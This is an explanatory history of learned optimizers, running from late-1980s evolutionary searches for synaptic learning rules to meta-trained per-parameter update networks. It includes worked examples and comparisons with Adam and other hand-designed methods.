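# Learned optimizers: a history from early meta-learning to per-parameter networks

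## What a learned optimizer is and how one is trained

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on some data. The optimizer, or update rule, computes each change. The optimizers in everyday use are short formulas designed by hand. A learned optimizer is an update rule with adjustable numbers of its own, set beforehand by training or search. This earlier stage runs the rule on many training problems, usually small ones, and adjusts its numbers so that the losses fall faster or further.

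The idea of learning an optimizer comes from the rest of machine learning. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) observed that learned features had replaced hand-designed ones with great success, while people still designed optimization algorithms by hand. Optimizers were still mostly hand-designed in 2026, when *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for large language models, described AdamW, a variant of a method from 2014, as the dominant choice.

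### Hand-designed rules: gradient descent, momentum, Adam

Write θₜ for the weights at step t. At each step the computer draws a small batch of data and calculates the gradient gₜ, which holds, for every weight, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The number η is the learning rate, or step size, and the practitioner picks it. One η serves every weight, although slopes in different parts of a network can differ greatly in size. Momentum keeps a running sum uₜ of past gradients and steps along that instead:

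uₜ = β uₜ₋₁ + gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η uₜ

The update uₜ expands to gₜ + βgₜ₋₁ + β²gₜ₋₂ + …, so with β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps back keeps about 35% of its original weight. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel in this sum, while those that agree in sign add up.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
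vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), with t starting at 1. Both averages start at zero, so without these corrections they would be too small early on. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The division by √v̂ₜ matters most because it keeps the step size at roughly η or less, whatever the scale of the loss. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m̂ₜ and √v̂ₜ would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay almost exactly the same. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step, separately from the gradient term.

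These optimizers all fit the definition in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019), where an optimizer is a map from the history of weights, losses and gradients, together with a few settings (hyperparameters), to the next weights. In a hand-designed optimizer, the form of that map is fixed before any training. The same map also applies to every weight, so if a weight in the first layer and a weight in the last have had the same gradients, Adam changes both by the same amount. No theorem singles out Adam's map for neural networks. Kingma and Ba proved a convergence bound for convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, and noted that the analysis does not apply to non-convex losses such as those of neural networks. Their argument for using Adam on neural networks was that it worked in experiments.

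### A rule with parameters of its own

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, get from gradient descent to a learned optimizer in one move. Gradient descent subtracts U(g; η) = ηg from the weights, a function with a single adjustable number. Put a more flexible function in its place, with many adjustable numbers φ:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − U(gₜ, sₜ; φ)

The numbers φ are the meta-parameters. The state sₜ is what the rule carries from one step to the next, such as running averages like Adam's. U can also take other inputs, such as the weight's current value, the current loss, and how much of the run is complete.

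In most designs U is a small neural network, and the optimizer runs a copy of it for every weight of the optimizee (the network in training). All copies share the same φ, but each keeps its own state. Researchers call this a per-parameter or coordinatewise optimizer. This design keeps φ small and lets one rule train an optimizee of any size. *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes one with only 197 meta-parameters. Adam has the same structure, so a learned rule of this type can be used in its place.

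### The inner loop and the outer loop

Finding good values for φ takes two nested training loops. The unit of data is a task, which consists of an optimizee architecture, a way of initializing its weights, a dataset, and a loss. The inner loop is ordinary training. It starts the optimizee from fresh weights and applies U for T steps, where T is called the horizon, while φ stays constant. The outer loop, or meta-training, changes φ based on how that run went and starts again on another task. An inner run during meta-training is called an unroll.

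To say how a run went, the outer loop needs a score, the meta-loss. A common choice is the optimizee's average loss over the run, averaged again over tasks:

M(φ) = average over tasks of (1/T) · [ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂) + … + ℓ(θ_T)]

The outer loop can instead minimize only the final loss ℓ(θ_T), which seems more natural because people want the finished network. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this because only the last step would then provide a training signal. Metz, Harrison and colleagues used it for VeLO and got lower final losses than with the average, but the resulting optimizers sometimes let the loss plateau or even rise in the middle of a run. A third option is to score the run on data outside the training set, which favours rules whose networks generalize well.

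The meta-gradient is the derivative of M with respect to φ, and the outer loop moves φ against it, usually with Adam or AdamW. A small change in φ alters the first update, which alters the weights, which alters the next gradient and update, and so on through all T steps. Backpropagation can compute this derivative exactly, but over long runs the result becomes so erratic that most recent work perturbs φ at random and compares the losses instead. Runs also take a lot of compute, so many projects truncate them, updating φ after each short segment. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) updated φ every 50 steps, in unrolls of 100 to 2,000 steps.

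### A worked example with one weight

A small example has an optimizee with a single weight x and two tasks, each with loss f(x) = ½ax². The shallow task has a = 1 and the steep one has a = 4. Both start at x = 1, where the losses are 0.5 and 2, and both have their minimum at x = 0. The update rule is gradient descent, so its only meta-parameter is the step size η. The horizon is one step.

The gradient at x = 1 is a, so one inner step lands on x = 1 − ηa. Adding up the two losses there gives the meta-loss:

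M(η) = ½(1 − η)² + 2(1 − 4η)²

Its derivative, the meta-gradient, is 65η − 17. If the outer loop starts at η = 0 with an outer step size of 0.01, the first meta-gradient is −17, so η rises to 0.17. The next meta-gradient is −5.95, and η rises to about 0.23, then 0.25. It converges to 17/65, or about 0.26, where the meta-gradient is zero. A step with this η leaves a loss of about 0.004 on the steep task and about 0.273 on the shallow one, which is more than half of the shallow task's starting loss.

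The best η is 1 for the shallow task alone and 1/4 for the steep task alone. The compromise is very close to 1/4 because the steep task's losses are larger and dominate the sum. A meta-loss that weights the tasks differently gives a different optimizer. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, divide each task's loss by its value before the unroll. Doing the same here moves the best η to 5/17, about 0.29, and leaves losses of about 0.249 on the shallow task and 0.062 on the steep one.

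No single step size can finish both tasks, however long the outer loop runs. A rule with memory can. Let it take any first step, from x₀ to x₁, and store the gradient g₀ = ax₀. The next gradient is g₁ = ax₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

a = (g₀ − g₁) / (x₀ − x₁)

and x₀ − x₁ is just the first step, which the rule itself computed. Now subtract g₁/a from x₁. Since g₁/a equals x₁, the second step lands exactly on zero, in either task. With a first step size of 17/65, the shallow task goes from 1 to 48/65 to 0, and the steep one from 1 to −3/65 to 0. An extra input would do even better: a rule that received a directly could divide by it and finish on its first step.

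Numerical analysts know the two-gradient rule as the secant method, so nobody needs meta-training to find it. In real networks, gradients come from random batches, noise obscures small differences between them, and the curvature involves every pair of weights rather than a single number. It is unclear how best to use the gradient history under those conditions, and learned optimizers are meant to solve that problem.

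Both tasks in the example start at 1 and end at 0, so a rule that ignored the gradient and always subtracted 1 would get a perfect meta-loss after one step. (Adam with η = 1 does approximately this on its first step.) That rule fails from any other starting point. The two-gradient rule works from any starting point, but the meta-loss on these two tasks does not favour it.

### Tuning, learned starting points and learned rules

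The first half of the example was hyperparameter tuning, a search for the best value of one number. Metz, Freeman and colleagues concede in *Practical Tradeoffs* that there is "no formal difference" between that and training a learned optimizer. The difference is in scale. Random search can tune a handful of settings but not hundreds of neural-network weights, so meta-training needs gradients or estimates of them. Scale also changes what the rule can express, as with the move from a fixed step size to a rule that computes it.

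Tuning an optimizer by gradient descent does not by itself make it a learned optimizer in this sense. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) tune an optimizer's hyperparameters by gradient descent, then tune the hyperparameters of that process the same way, and so on through further levels, but they keep the optimizer's hand-designed formula. Hyperparameter controllers are an intermediate case, in which a trained network sets Adam's learning rate and decay rates during training and Adam's formula computes the updates.

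The same two loops can learn an initialization instead of an update rule. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) uses one or a few steps of plain gradient descent as the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that those few steps are enough to perform well on a new task. In the worked example, the best starting point is x = 0, which solves both tasks before any step but doesn't specify how to move from any other point. A learned starting point also fits only its own architecture, while a coordinatewise update rule can be applied to others.

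### The tests a learned optimizer faces

Whether a learned optimizer works beyond the problems it was trained on has to be tested. Good performance on tasks, network sizes or horizons that meta-training did not include is called meta-generalization. Even small changes to the task can be enough to cause failure. The optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues still worked when the network had a second hidden layer, but not when it had a different activation function (the simple nonlinearity inside each unit).

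A learned rule must also work on networks much larger than those it was meta-trained on, because meta-training on large networks is too expensive for most groups. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, meta-trained on one-layer networks 32 units wide. Their best optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed method that treats each weight matrix as a whole, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon beat it at 1.3 billion parameters.

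Another problem is that short unrolls train a rule to do well on short runs. In the worked example, the step size 17/65 is best for one step, but the best fixed step size for very long runs is 0.4. After ten steps, 0.4 leaves a summed loss of about 0.0001, against 0.0012 for 17/65. Huang and colleagues add that meta-training normally restarts every unroll from random weights, which devotes much of the training to early steps that the rule already handles well and too little to the later ones where it fails.

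A learned rule also takes time and memory at every step. Adam stores two extra numbers per weight. Counting the weights themselves, Moudgil and colleagues put Adam's memory at three times the parameter count and Celo2's at about five. They also report that Celo2's runtime is 1.3 times Adam's, because of a matrix operation it borrows from Muon. The relative slowdown depends on the task. In the *Practical Tradeoffs* experiments, one older learned optimizer took more than five times as long per step as a hand-designed one on a small fully connected network, but the overhead was small on a convolutional network, where computing the gradients is most of the work.

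Meta-training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip), while Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and the optimizer of Choi, Maulana and Jung took 0.87. Metz, Harrison and colleagues point out that meta-training on a single task is rarely worth the compute, even though it produces an excellent optimizer for that task. The optimizer has to be reused many times to justify its meta-training, which is why meta-generalization matters so much in practice.

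All of these tests need a baseline, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. Choi, Shallue and colleagues found that they could change the ranking of optimizers by changing the range of hyperparameters they searched. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) benchmarked 11 optimizers for training language models and traced many reported speedups over AdamW to poor tuning of the AdamW baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest speedup over a well-tuned AdamW was 1.1 times.

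Choi, Maulana and Jung compared their learned optimizer with both default and tuned optimizers. Across 12 tasks, it improved on Adam with default settings by 5.3% on average, while tuning Adam separately for each task gained 2.9% and tuning plain momentum gained 3.7%. On one task, classifying images from the 100-category CIFAR-100 dataset, the learned optimizer reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for default Adam, 32.4% for tuned Adam and 33.5% for tuned AdamW. However, tuning AdamW for that one task took 7.52 GPU-hours, 8.6 times as many as meta-training the learned optimizer for all 12.

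## 1987–2000: searching for the learning rule of a single connection

Researchers began to search for learning rules in the late 1980s, soon after backpropagation had made it practical to train networks with several layers. Backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight by passing the output errors backwards through the layers. Most of the early learning rules did not use gradients. They changed each weight using little more than the signals at the two ends of its connection, and researchers had to find rules whose changes would together make the network learn.

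### Evolution applied to itself

Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, proposed evolving the method of evolution itself, a broader aim than finding the rule for one connection. In its abstract, Schmidhuber argued that a small number of algorithms cannot capture learning, because a learner needs many strategies, each suited to its own context. He thought these strategies were too rich and varied to write down one by one, so the system should learn them too.

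The search method was genetic programming, which runs each computer program in a population on a problem, scores it, and builds the next population by randomly changing the better programs and swapping pieces between them. Normally a person writes the procedure that makes these changes. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the procedure is also a program in a population, and its score depends on how good the programs it produces are. The programs that modify these procedures can also evolve, as can the programs that modify them, and so on.

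Much of what people say about the thesis comes from Schmidhuber's own later accounts. In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called it the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) repeats this claim and describes a meta level, a meta-meta level and a meta-meta-meta level, along with a separate mechanism for learning from rewards. His account of the 1987 work reports no experiment in which the extra levels improved anything.

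Such an experiment would have needed a great deal of computation. Scoring one program at the second level requires a whole evolution at the first. If one evolution takes 40,000 evaluations, two levels take 1.6 billion and three take 64 trillion. Schmidhuber estimates that computing cost about 100 million times as much in 1987 as in 2026. He returned to self-modification in 1992–1993 with neural networks that change their own weights. Meanwhile, other researchers wrote the search method by hand and let it change only one small function.

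### One function for every connection

Yoshua Bengio and Samy Bengio (1990), in *Learning a Synaptic Learning Rule*, treated the rule for changing a connection as a function with adjustable numbers θ:

Δw = F(signals available at the connection; θ)

Here Δw is the change in the weight. A synapse is a connection between two neurons in a brain, and the Bengios wanted a rule that a real synapse could plausibly follow, so they gave F only local inputs, such as the activity of the neurons on either side. They used the same F, with the same θ, for many neurons. Later learned optimizers share this coordinatewise design, with θ as the meta-parameters.

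The outer loop can adjust θ by gradient descent if every step from θ to the network's final error is differentiable. A genetic algorithm, which evolves strings of bits or numbers, needs only the error. The group later added simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts some that increase the error to escape poor solutions, accepting fewer of them as the search goes on.

A synaptic rule has a harder task than an optimizer such as Adam, because it receives no gradient and must itself determine whether to increase or decrease each weight. This is especially difficult in a network with hidden layers (the layers between input and output), because the signals at an early connection provide little information about how that connection contributed to an error at the output.

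*On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1992) reports tests of the method on Boolean functions, classification, and conditioning in a circuit modelled on the sea slug *Aplysia*. Single-layer networks cannot compute some of the Boolean functions, so the rule also had to train hidden units.

### Chalmers's ten coefficients

David Chalmers, later well known as a philosopher of mind, removed the difficulty of hidden layers by leaving them out. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used networks whose inputs connect directly to one output unit. The rule for a connection could use four numbers: the activation a of the input, the output o, the correct answer t, and the current weight w. Chalmers let the weight change be any weighted sum of these four and their six pairwise products:

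Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

A 35-bit genome encoded the ten coefficients and the overall scale k₀. Five bits set k₀, one for its sign and four for its size, which was either zero or a power of two from 1/256 to 64. Each coefficient had three bits, one for its sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4.

One possible genome is

11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

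The first group has a sign bit of 1, meaning positive, followed by 1011, which is 11 in binary. Chalmers's code turns that into 2¹¹⁻⁹, so k₀ = 4. The group 010 gives k₈ = −2, and 110 gives k₉ = 2. All the other coefficients are zero, which leaves

Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

This is the delta rule, a standard hand-designed method for single-layer networks. If the output is too low, the rule raises the weights from active inputs, and if it is too high, it lowers them. A weight doesn't change if its input a is 0 or the output is correct. Chalmers's output units were sigmoids, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1. For these units, the delta rule is exactly gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, so the search could rediscover gradient descent without receiving a gradient.

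Chalmers prepared 30 tasks, each a mapping from two to seven input units to a single output. In one, the network had to report whether the fifth input was on; in another, it had to recognize one particular pattern. All the mappings were linearly separable, so a single-layer network could represent them. For each run he drew 20 tasks for evolution and kept the other 10 for testing.

To score a rule on a task, he started a network with random weights between −1 and 1 and trained it with the rule for ten passes over the examples. The score was 1 minus the average error, expressed as a percentage. Random guessing scores 50%, and the delta rule reached about 98%. The rule's fitness was its average score over the 20 tasks.

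The genetic algorithm ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 40 genomes. A genome's chance of reproducing was proportional to its fitness. In each generation, 80% of the population exchanged a stretch of bits with a partner, every bit had a 1% chance of flipping, and the best genome always survived. Each evolution took at most 800,000 short training runs, and somewhat fewer in practice because Chalmers stopped re-testing a rule after its fifteenth appearance.

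The initial rules scored between 40% and 60%, so they had learned practically nothing. The final rules of the ten runs averaged 92.3%. Simplifying the coefficients that Chalmers lists gives the following:

| Evolved rule for Δw | Runs | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) | 1 | 98.3% |
| 4a(t − o), the delta rule | 1 | 98.0% |
| 4(a − 0.25)(t − o) | 1 | 97.6% |
| ¼(4t − a − 2o − 2ao + 4at − 2ot) | 3 | 92.9% to 94.3% |
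| ¼(1 + w + 4a)(t − o) | 1 | 89.8% |
| a(t − o), the delta rule with a smaller step | 1 | 89.6% |
| Two other formulas | 2 | 89.8% and 79.2% |

The delta rule turned up twice here, and in perhaps 20% of all runs with similar settings. Three more runs ended with a multiple of the error t − o, the main component of the delta rule. Three other runs independently produced the same rule of a different kind. It raises weights when the answer should be 1 and lowers them when it should be 0, even after the network gets the answer right. When a, t and o all equal 1, for example, the error is zero, but the rule still adds 0.25 to the weight. Such a rule may behave badly if left running, but the fitness score covered only ten passes, so it did not penalize later problems. The delta rule with the smaller step lost more than eight points because ten passes were too few for it to finish learning.

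### How many tasks a general rule needs

The ten evolved rules averaged 91.9% on tasks that evolution had not used, only 0.4 points below their score on the evolution tasks. To test how far this result depended on having 20 tasks, Chalmers repeated the experiment with different numbers of tasks, doing ten runs for each number.

With a single evolution task, the best rules scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones, barely above chance. With up to nine evolution tasks, the rules did better than chance on new tasks but still clearly worse than on the tasks they had evolved on. With about ten, the gap nearly closed. Fitness on the evolution tasks stayed near 90% throughout, so that score alone could not show whether a rule would work on new tasks.

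A rule can score well on one of Chalmers's example tasks without learning. The task is to recognize one pattern, and only one of its twelve correct answers is 1. A rule that lowers every weight, regardless of the correct answers, produces a network that always outputs 0 and scores about 92%. On another of his tasks, where eight of the twelve correct answers are 1, the same rule would score 33%. With both tasks in the environment, a rule has to use the correct answers to do well. The rule that always subtracts 1 from the weight, in the previous section's one-weight example, fails in the same way. Three decades later, researchers assembled thousands of tasks for meta-training for the reason Chalmers had found, that a diverse set of tasks rules out shortcuts that work on a narrow one.

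However, his test of generality was mild. The new tasks came from the same pool of 30 as the old ones, and he used the same type of network and the same ten passes. The test could not show whether a rule would work on a larger network, on one with hidden layers, or for a longer run.

Bengio, Bengio and colleagues (1993), in *Generalization of a Parametric Learning Rule*, drew on Vladimir Vapnik's work on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on the examples used to fit it. For a learning rule, each example is a whole task. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the possible gap between performance on old and new tasks grows no faster than √(h/N), where N is the number of tasks and h is the rule's capacity, a measure of how many different behaviours its parameters allow. Halving this gap takes about four times as many tasks, and a more flexible rule needs more tasks for the same gap. Bengio,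 Bengio and Cloutier (1995), in *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs*, developed the analysis and reported experiments that agreed with it.

Guarantees of this type are very conservative. Chalmers's 35 bits allow at most 34 billion rules. For that many rules and 20 randomly drawn tasks, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the rules at once) guarantees with 95% confidence only that no rule scores more than 83 points worse on new tasks than on the original 20. Chalmers measured a drop of 0.4 points. Guaranteeing a drop of at most 5 points would take about 5,500 tasks. The bound has to cover the unluckiest choice among all 34 billion rules, but most rules that do well on 20 varied mappings probably do so by using the error. The theory correctly predicts that more tasks help, but Chalmers could find the useful number, about ten, only by experiment.

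### Who chooses the space of rules

Chalmers acknowledged a weakness in his design. He had picked a formula that could express the delta rule, and he wrote that this was not entirely a coincidence. He thought the choice was fair for single-layer networks, since the known solution was so simple, but he saw no such easy choice for backpropagation. Evolving it would take either a very complex genetic code or a simple one "rigged in advance to allow backpropagation as a possibility". He considered the most interesting case to be the one where nobody knows what a good rule looks like, but then there is also no way to know what the code should allow.

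Chalmers's formula was too narrow even for some single-layer rules. If the loss is squared error instead of cross-entropy, gradient descent on a sigmoid unit changes the weight in proportion to a(t − o)o(1 − o). Expanding this expression gives products of up to four quantities, while Chalmers's formula allows products of at most two.

He suggested genetic programming because a program can grow as large as it needs to. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) tried this in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, letting evolution choose the rule's form and number of parameters as well as their values. On classification tasks, it found better rules than their other search methods had, and the best one outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks. William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming describes that rule as similar to backpropagation, but with the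 differential cubed. If this refers to the slope of the unit's sigmoid, cubing it concentrates learning on units with outputs near 0.5. The slope at an output of 0.5 is 2.8 times the slope at 0.9, and after cubing the ratio is about 21.

Five years later, Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, objected that this search had not escaped the problem. It built rules from the sending unit's output and the receiving unit's error and activation slope, the same quantities that backpropagation uses. They added that Bengio and colleagues had tested the winning rule only on a very specific problem.

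Radi and Poli chose networks that backpropagation cannot train. Each unit has a step activation, which outputs 1 if its input exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so there is no useful gradient. They evolved one rule for the output layer and another for the hidden layer, using populations of 2,000 to 5,000 programs. An average run took ten days of computing. They scored the rules on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and tried the most successful ones on the same task with three inputs before deciding which to test further.

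All the output-layer rules that Radi and Poli present contain the delta rule. The best hidden-layer rule is less familiar. If a hidden unit is on, the rule strengthens all its incoming connections, whatever the inputs were. If the unit is off but an input is on, the rule strengthens that input's connection when the error signal reaching the unit is above 0.1 and weakens it when the signal is below 0.1. Radi and Poli explain that hidden units must be active to influence the output, and that the second part of the rule keeps them from being on all the time and passing on no information.

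This pair of rules succeeded in all 20 attempts on each of five problems. On XOR it needed 15.8 passes on average, compared with 25.9 for Rprop, a fast variant of backpropagation, on an equivalent network with sigmoid units. The two other pairs Radi and Poli report also solved XOR every time, but on the four-input version one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the other in none. Again, the general rules could not be identified from scores on one task. The hidden-layer rules were also not fully local. Their error signal was the sum of the errors in the next layer, weighted by the connections to that layer, as in backpropagation but without the derivatives.

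### Hebb's rule in binary networks

Jonathan Baxter looked for learning in networks where no ready-made solution was known. His paper *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter, 2025) first appeared in a 1992 book, and he posted it online in December 2025. He studied networks simple enough to analyse completely. Every unit is either +1 or −1. A connection has weight +1 or −1, or is absent, and some weights are fixed while others are learnable. At every step, a learnable weight takes a new value that depends only on the two units it connects.

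Two binary units have four joint states, so a four-bit table specifies the whole learning rule, and only 16 rules are possible. The rest of the genome describes the wiring, which takes 75 bits for a network of five units. Baxter was therefore mainly evolving an architecture in which a very simple rule could produce learning.

The task was to learn any of the four Boolean functions of one input: always −1, always +1, copy the input, or reverse it. During training, the environment held the input and output units at the correct values while the rest of the network updated itself. The environment then released the output unit, and the network had to produce the right answer. Baxter ran populations of 8,192 networks on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer that could give each network its own processor.

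In Baxter's first experiments, the functions and examples always came in the same order, with the same number of updates. The evolved networks learned under those conditions but failed if they changed even slightly. Baxter then randomized the order and the number of updates, and tested each network five times per generation, the fewest tests that consistently produced general learning. Even with five tests, the best network in a typical run reached a perfect score several generations before it could learn under all conditions. Chalmers had needed to vary what the networks learned, and Baxter found that the order and number of updates had to vary too.

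Networks with fewer than three hidden units never succeeded. With three, four of five runs produced a network that learned perfectly in all 7,680 test conditions, the fastest within 35 generations. The fifth had not done so after 200, when Baxter stopped it. All five runs chose the same learning rule out of the 16:

new weight = aᵢ × aⱼ

This is a binary form of the rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for the brain in 1949. The weight becomes +1 when the two units agree and −1 when they differ. Five random picks would all be Hebb's rule about once in a million tries, so the rule clearly had an advantage for this task. Baxter conjectured that Hebb's rule needs the fewest hidden units, and that this efficiency might help to explain why animal brains use it. His results fit the first conjecture, but networks with five units are weak evidence for the second.

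Baxter also worked out how one of the successful networks learns. With its input held constant, the network always settles into one of four stable states, one for each function, and training pushes it into the right one. The state involves the hidden units as much as the two learnable weights, neither of which stores the answer for a single input. The ability to learn depends on the wiring and the rule together, so there is little reason to expect the evolved rule to work in a network with different wiring.

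### A network in place of the formula

Runarsson and Jonsson (2000), in *Evolution and Design of Distributed Learning Rules*, replaced the formula with a small neural network. Evolution set this network's weights, and its outputs determined how the weights of another network changed. Like Chalmers, they applied the rule to single-layer networks. A neural network can approximate relationships that his ten coefficients could not express, such as thresholds and products of four quantities, without the designer having to list them beforehand. But the designer still chooses the inputs, and an evolved network is much harder to understand than a formula like 8a(t − o).

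Later work took local rules far beyond these small tasks. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) meta-trained a neuron-local rule that learns from unlabelled data, and scored it by how useful the resulting features were for classification with few labels. The rule worked on networks with different widths and depths from those used in meta-training, and one meta-trained on images carried over to a text task. In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) replaced each weight with a tiny recurrent network, all sharing the same parameters. They trained this system to carry out backpropagation by running only forward, and found other learning algorithms that worked on datasets outside meta-training. In neuroscience, Confavreux, Zenke and colleagues used meta-learning to recover synaptic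 rules that could give a network a chosen function, in *A meta-learning approach to (re)discover plasticity rules that carve a desired function*. None of these methods has displaced backpropagation for training large networks, and most later learned optimizers take its gradients as input.

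## 1990–2001: gradient descent on the learning procedure itself

Each training run in an evolutionary search yields only one score, so a search like Chalmers's takes hundreds of thousands of runs. A meta-gradient provides much more information per run, because it indicates which way to change every meta-parameter. The Bengios' synaptic rule could already be optimized with meta-gradients, and during the 1990s other researchers went beyond short formulas and tried to make whole learning procedures differentiable.

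### Networks that learn with fixed weights

A recurrent network has connections that form loops, so signals can circulate from one step to the next. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that such a network can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use while all its weights stay constant. The circulating signals store what the network learns. To demonstrate this, they converted a network that learns by backpropagation into one with fixed weights.

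The simplest example of the conversion is a single synapse with weight w and output y = wx. It learns by the delta rule, w ← w + ηδx, where y* is the correct output and δ = y* − y is the error.

1. At the start, the synapse multiplies x by w, and a separate program computes the new weight from x, y, δ and the old weight.
2. A small network replaces the program. One that computes the same function must exist, because neural networks can approximate practically any function. It also needs access to the old weight, so one of its units sends its output s back to itself through a connection of weight 1. The signal s now has the value that w had.
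3. A unit that multiplies two signals replaces the synapse. It receives s and x and outputs their product, so no weight has to change any more.
4. If the hardware has no multiplying units, a group of ordinary units can approximate the product. One way is to use sx = ¼[(s + x)² − (s − x)²], which requires only squares and sums.

Ignoring delays between units, the result is

s ← 1 · s + η · δx
y = sx

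With x = 1, y* = 3 and η = 0.5, the signal s goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, as the weight would under the delta rule. The only weights left are the constants 1 and η, and they define the learning algorithm. If the loop's weight is 0.9 instead of 1, the loop loses a tenth of the stored value at every step, and s settles at 2.5 instead of approaching 3.

Cotter and Conwell concluded that a system can learn without changing its synapses. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), they added that fixed weights would suit electronic chips and optical hardware, and that understanding a biological network might require measuring fixed parameters spread throughout it. Younger, Conwell and Cotter compared the signals looping through such a network to short-term memory in *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (1999).

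In the conversion, the designer already knows the learning algorithm and builds a network to carry it out. But η and the loop's weight are now ordinary network weights, and the error is a differentiable function of them, so gradient descent on these weights would improve the learning algorithm. Younger and two colleagues used fixed-weight networks this way in 2001.

### A network that rewrites its own weights

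In Schmidhuber's design, the weights do change during learning, and the network itself decides how. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, gave a recurrent network four additions:

- Extra input units report the errors the network has just made.
- Every connection has an address, written as a binary number.
- A group of "analyzing" units can spell out an address. On the next step, another input unit receives the weight of the connection at that address.
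- A group of "modifying" units can also spell out an address, and an output unit called Δ supplies the amount to add to the weight there.

The last of these follows the equation

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + Δ · g(distance² between the modifying units' activations and the address of wᵢⱼ)

where g equals 1 at zero distance and falls quickly towards 0. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten modifying units, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To raise the weight at address 5 by 0.3, it sets those units to 0000000101 and Δ to 0.3. The addresses also cover the connections that lead to the modifying units, so the network can change the way it makes changes, and then change that too. Schmidhuber's thesis of 1987 had used a separate level of programs for each of these steps, whereas here a single set of weights contains all of them.

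The function g is smooth, so the total error over a training sequence is differentiable with respect to the weights at the start of the sequence. The outer loop performs gradient descent on these starting weights. The network then modifies its weights as it runs through the next sequence, and the outer loop discards the modified weights at the end. Schmidhuber considered discarding them a major weakness. He suggested testing the final weights against the best earlier ones and keeping the final weights if they did better. Either way, the rule that lower error is better had to be one the network could not change.

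In principle, this network can run any learning algorithm that fits in its memory and time. Andrychowicz and colleagues later called it perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but wrote that this generality made the learning rules very difficult to train. Schmidhuber's own analysis supports that view. The computation per time step grows with n² log n, where n is the number of connections, so 1,000 connections need on the order of 10 million operations per step. He also expected the error to have many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck even though better solutions exist.

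The addressing scheme probably made this worse, although that is an inference from the equations. A network with random starting weights writes arbitrary amounts to arbitrary addresses, which mostly does damage. If g is narrow, the gradient also contains almost no information about a useful address unless the modifying units are already close to it. The delta rule in the fixed-weight example has one adjustable number and learns with almost any small positive value, whereas a self-referential network first has to learn to change its weights in a way that helps at all.

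Schmidhuber reported no experiments in the paper, which he intended only as proof that such algorithms are possible. He made the same case in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (1993) and mentioned a variant that needs less computation for the gradient and has less trouble with local minima.

### Learning a step size for every weight

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, left almost everything about the learning rule fixed. His Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta algorithm (IDBD), published in 1992, applies the delta rule to a linear model and learns only the step sizes, one for each weight. The model's output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and each weight follows

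wᵢ ← wᵢ + ηᵢδxᵢ, with ηᵢ = exp(bᵢ)

IDBD adjusts bᵢ, the logarithm of each step size ηᵢ, so the step sizes stay positive and change by a percentage at each update.

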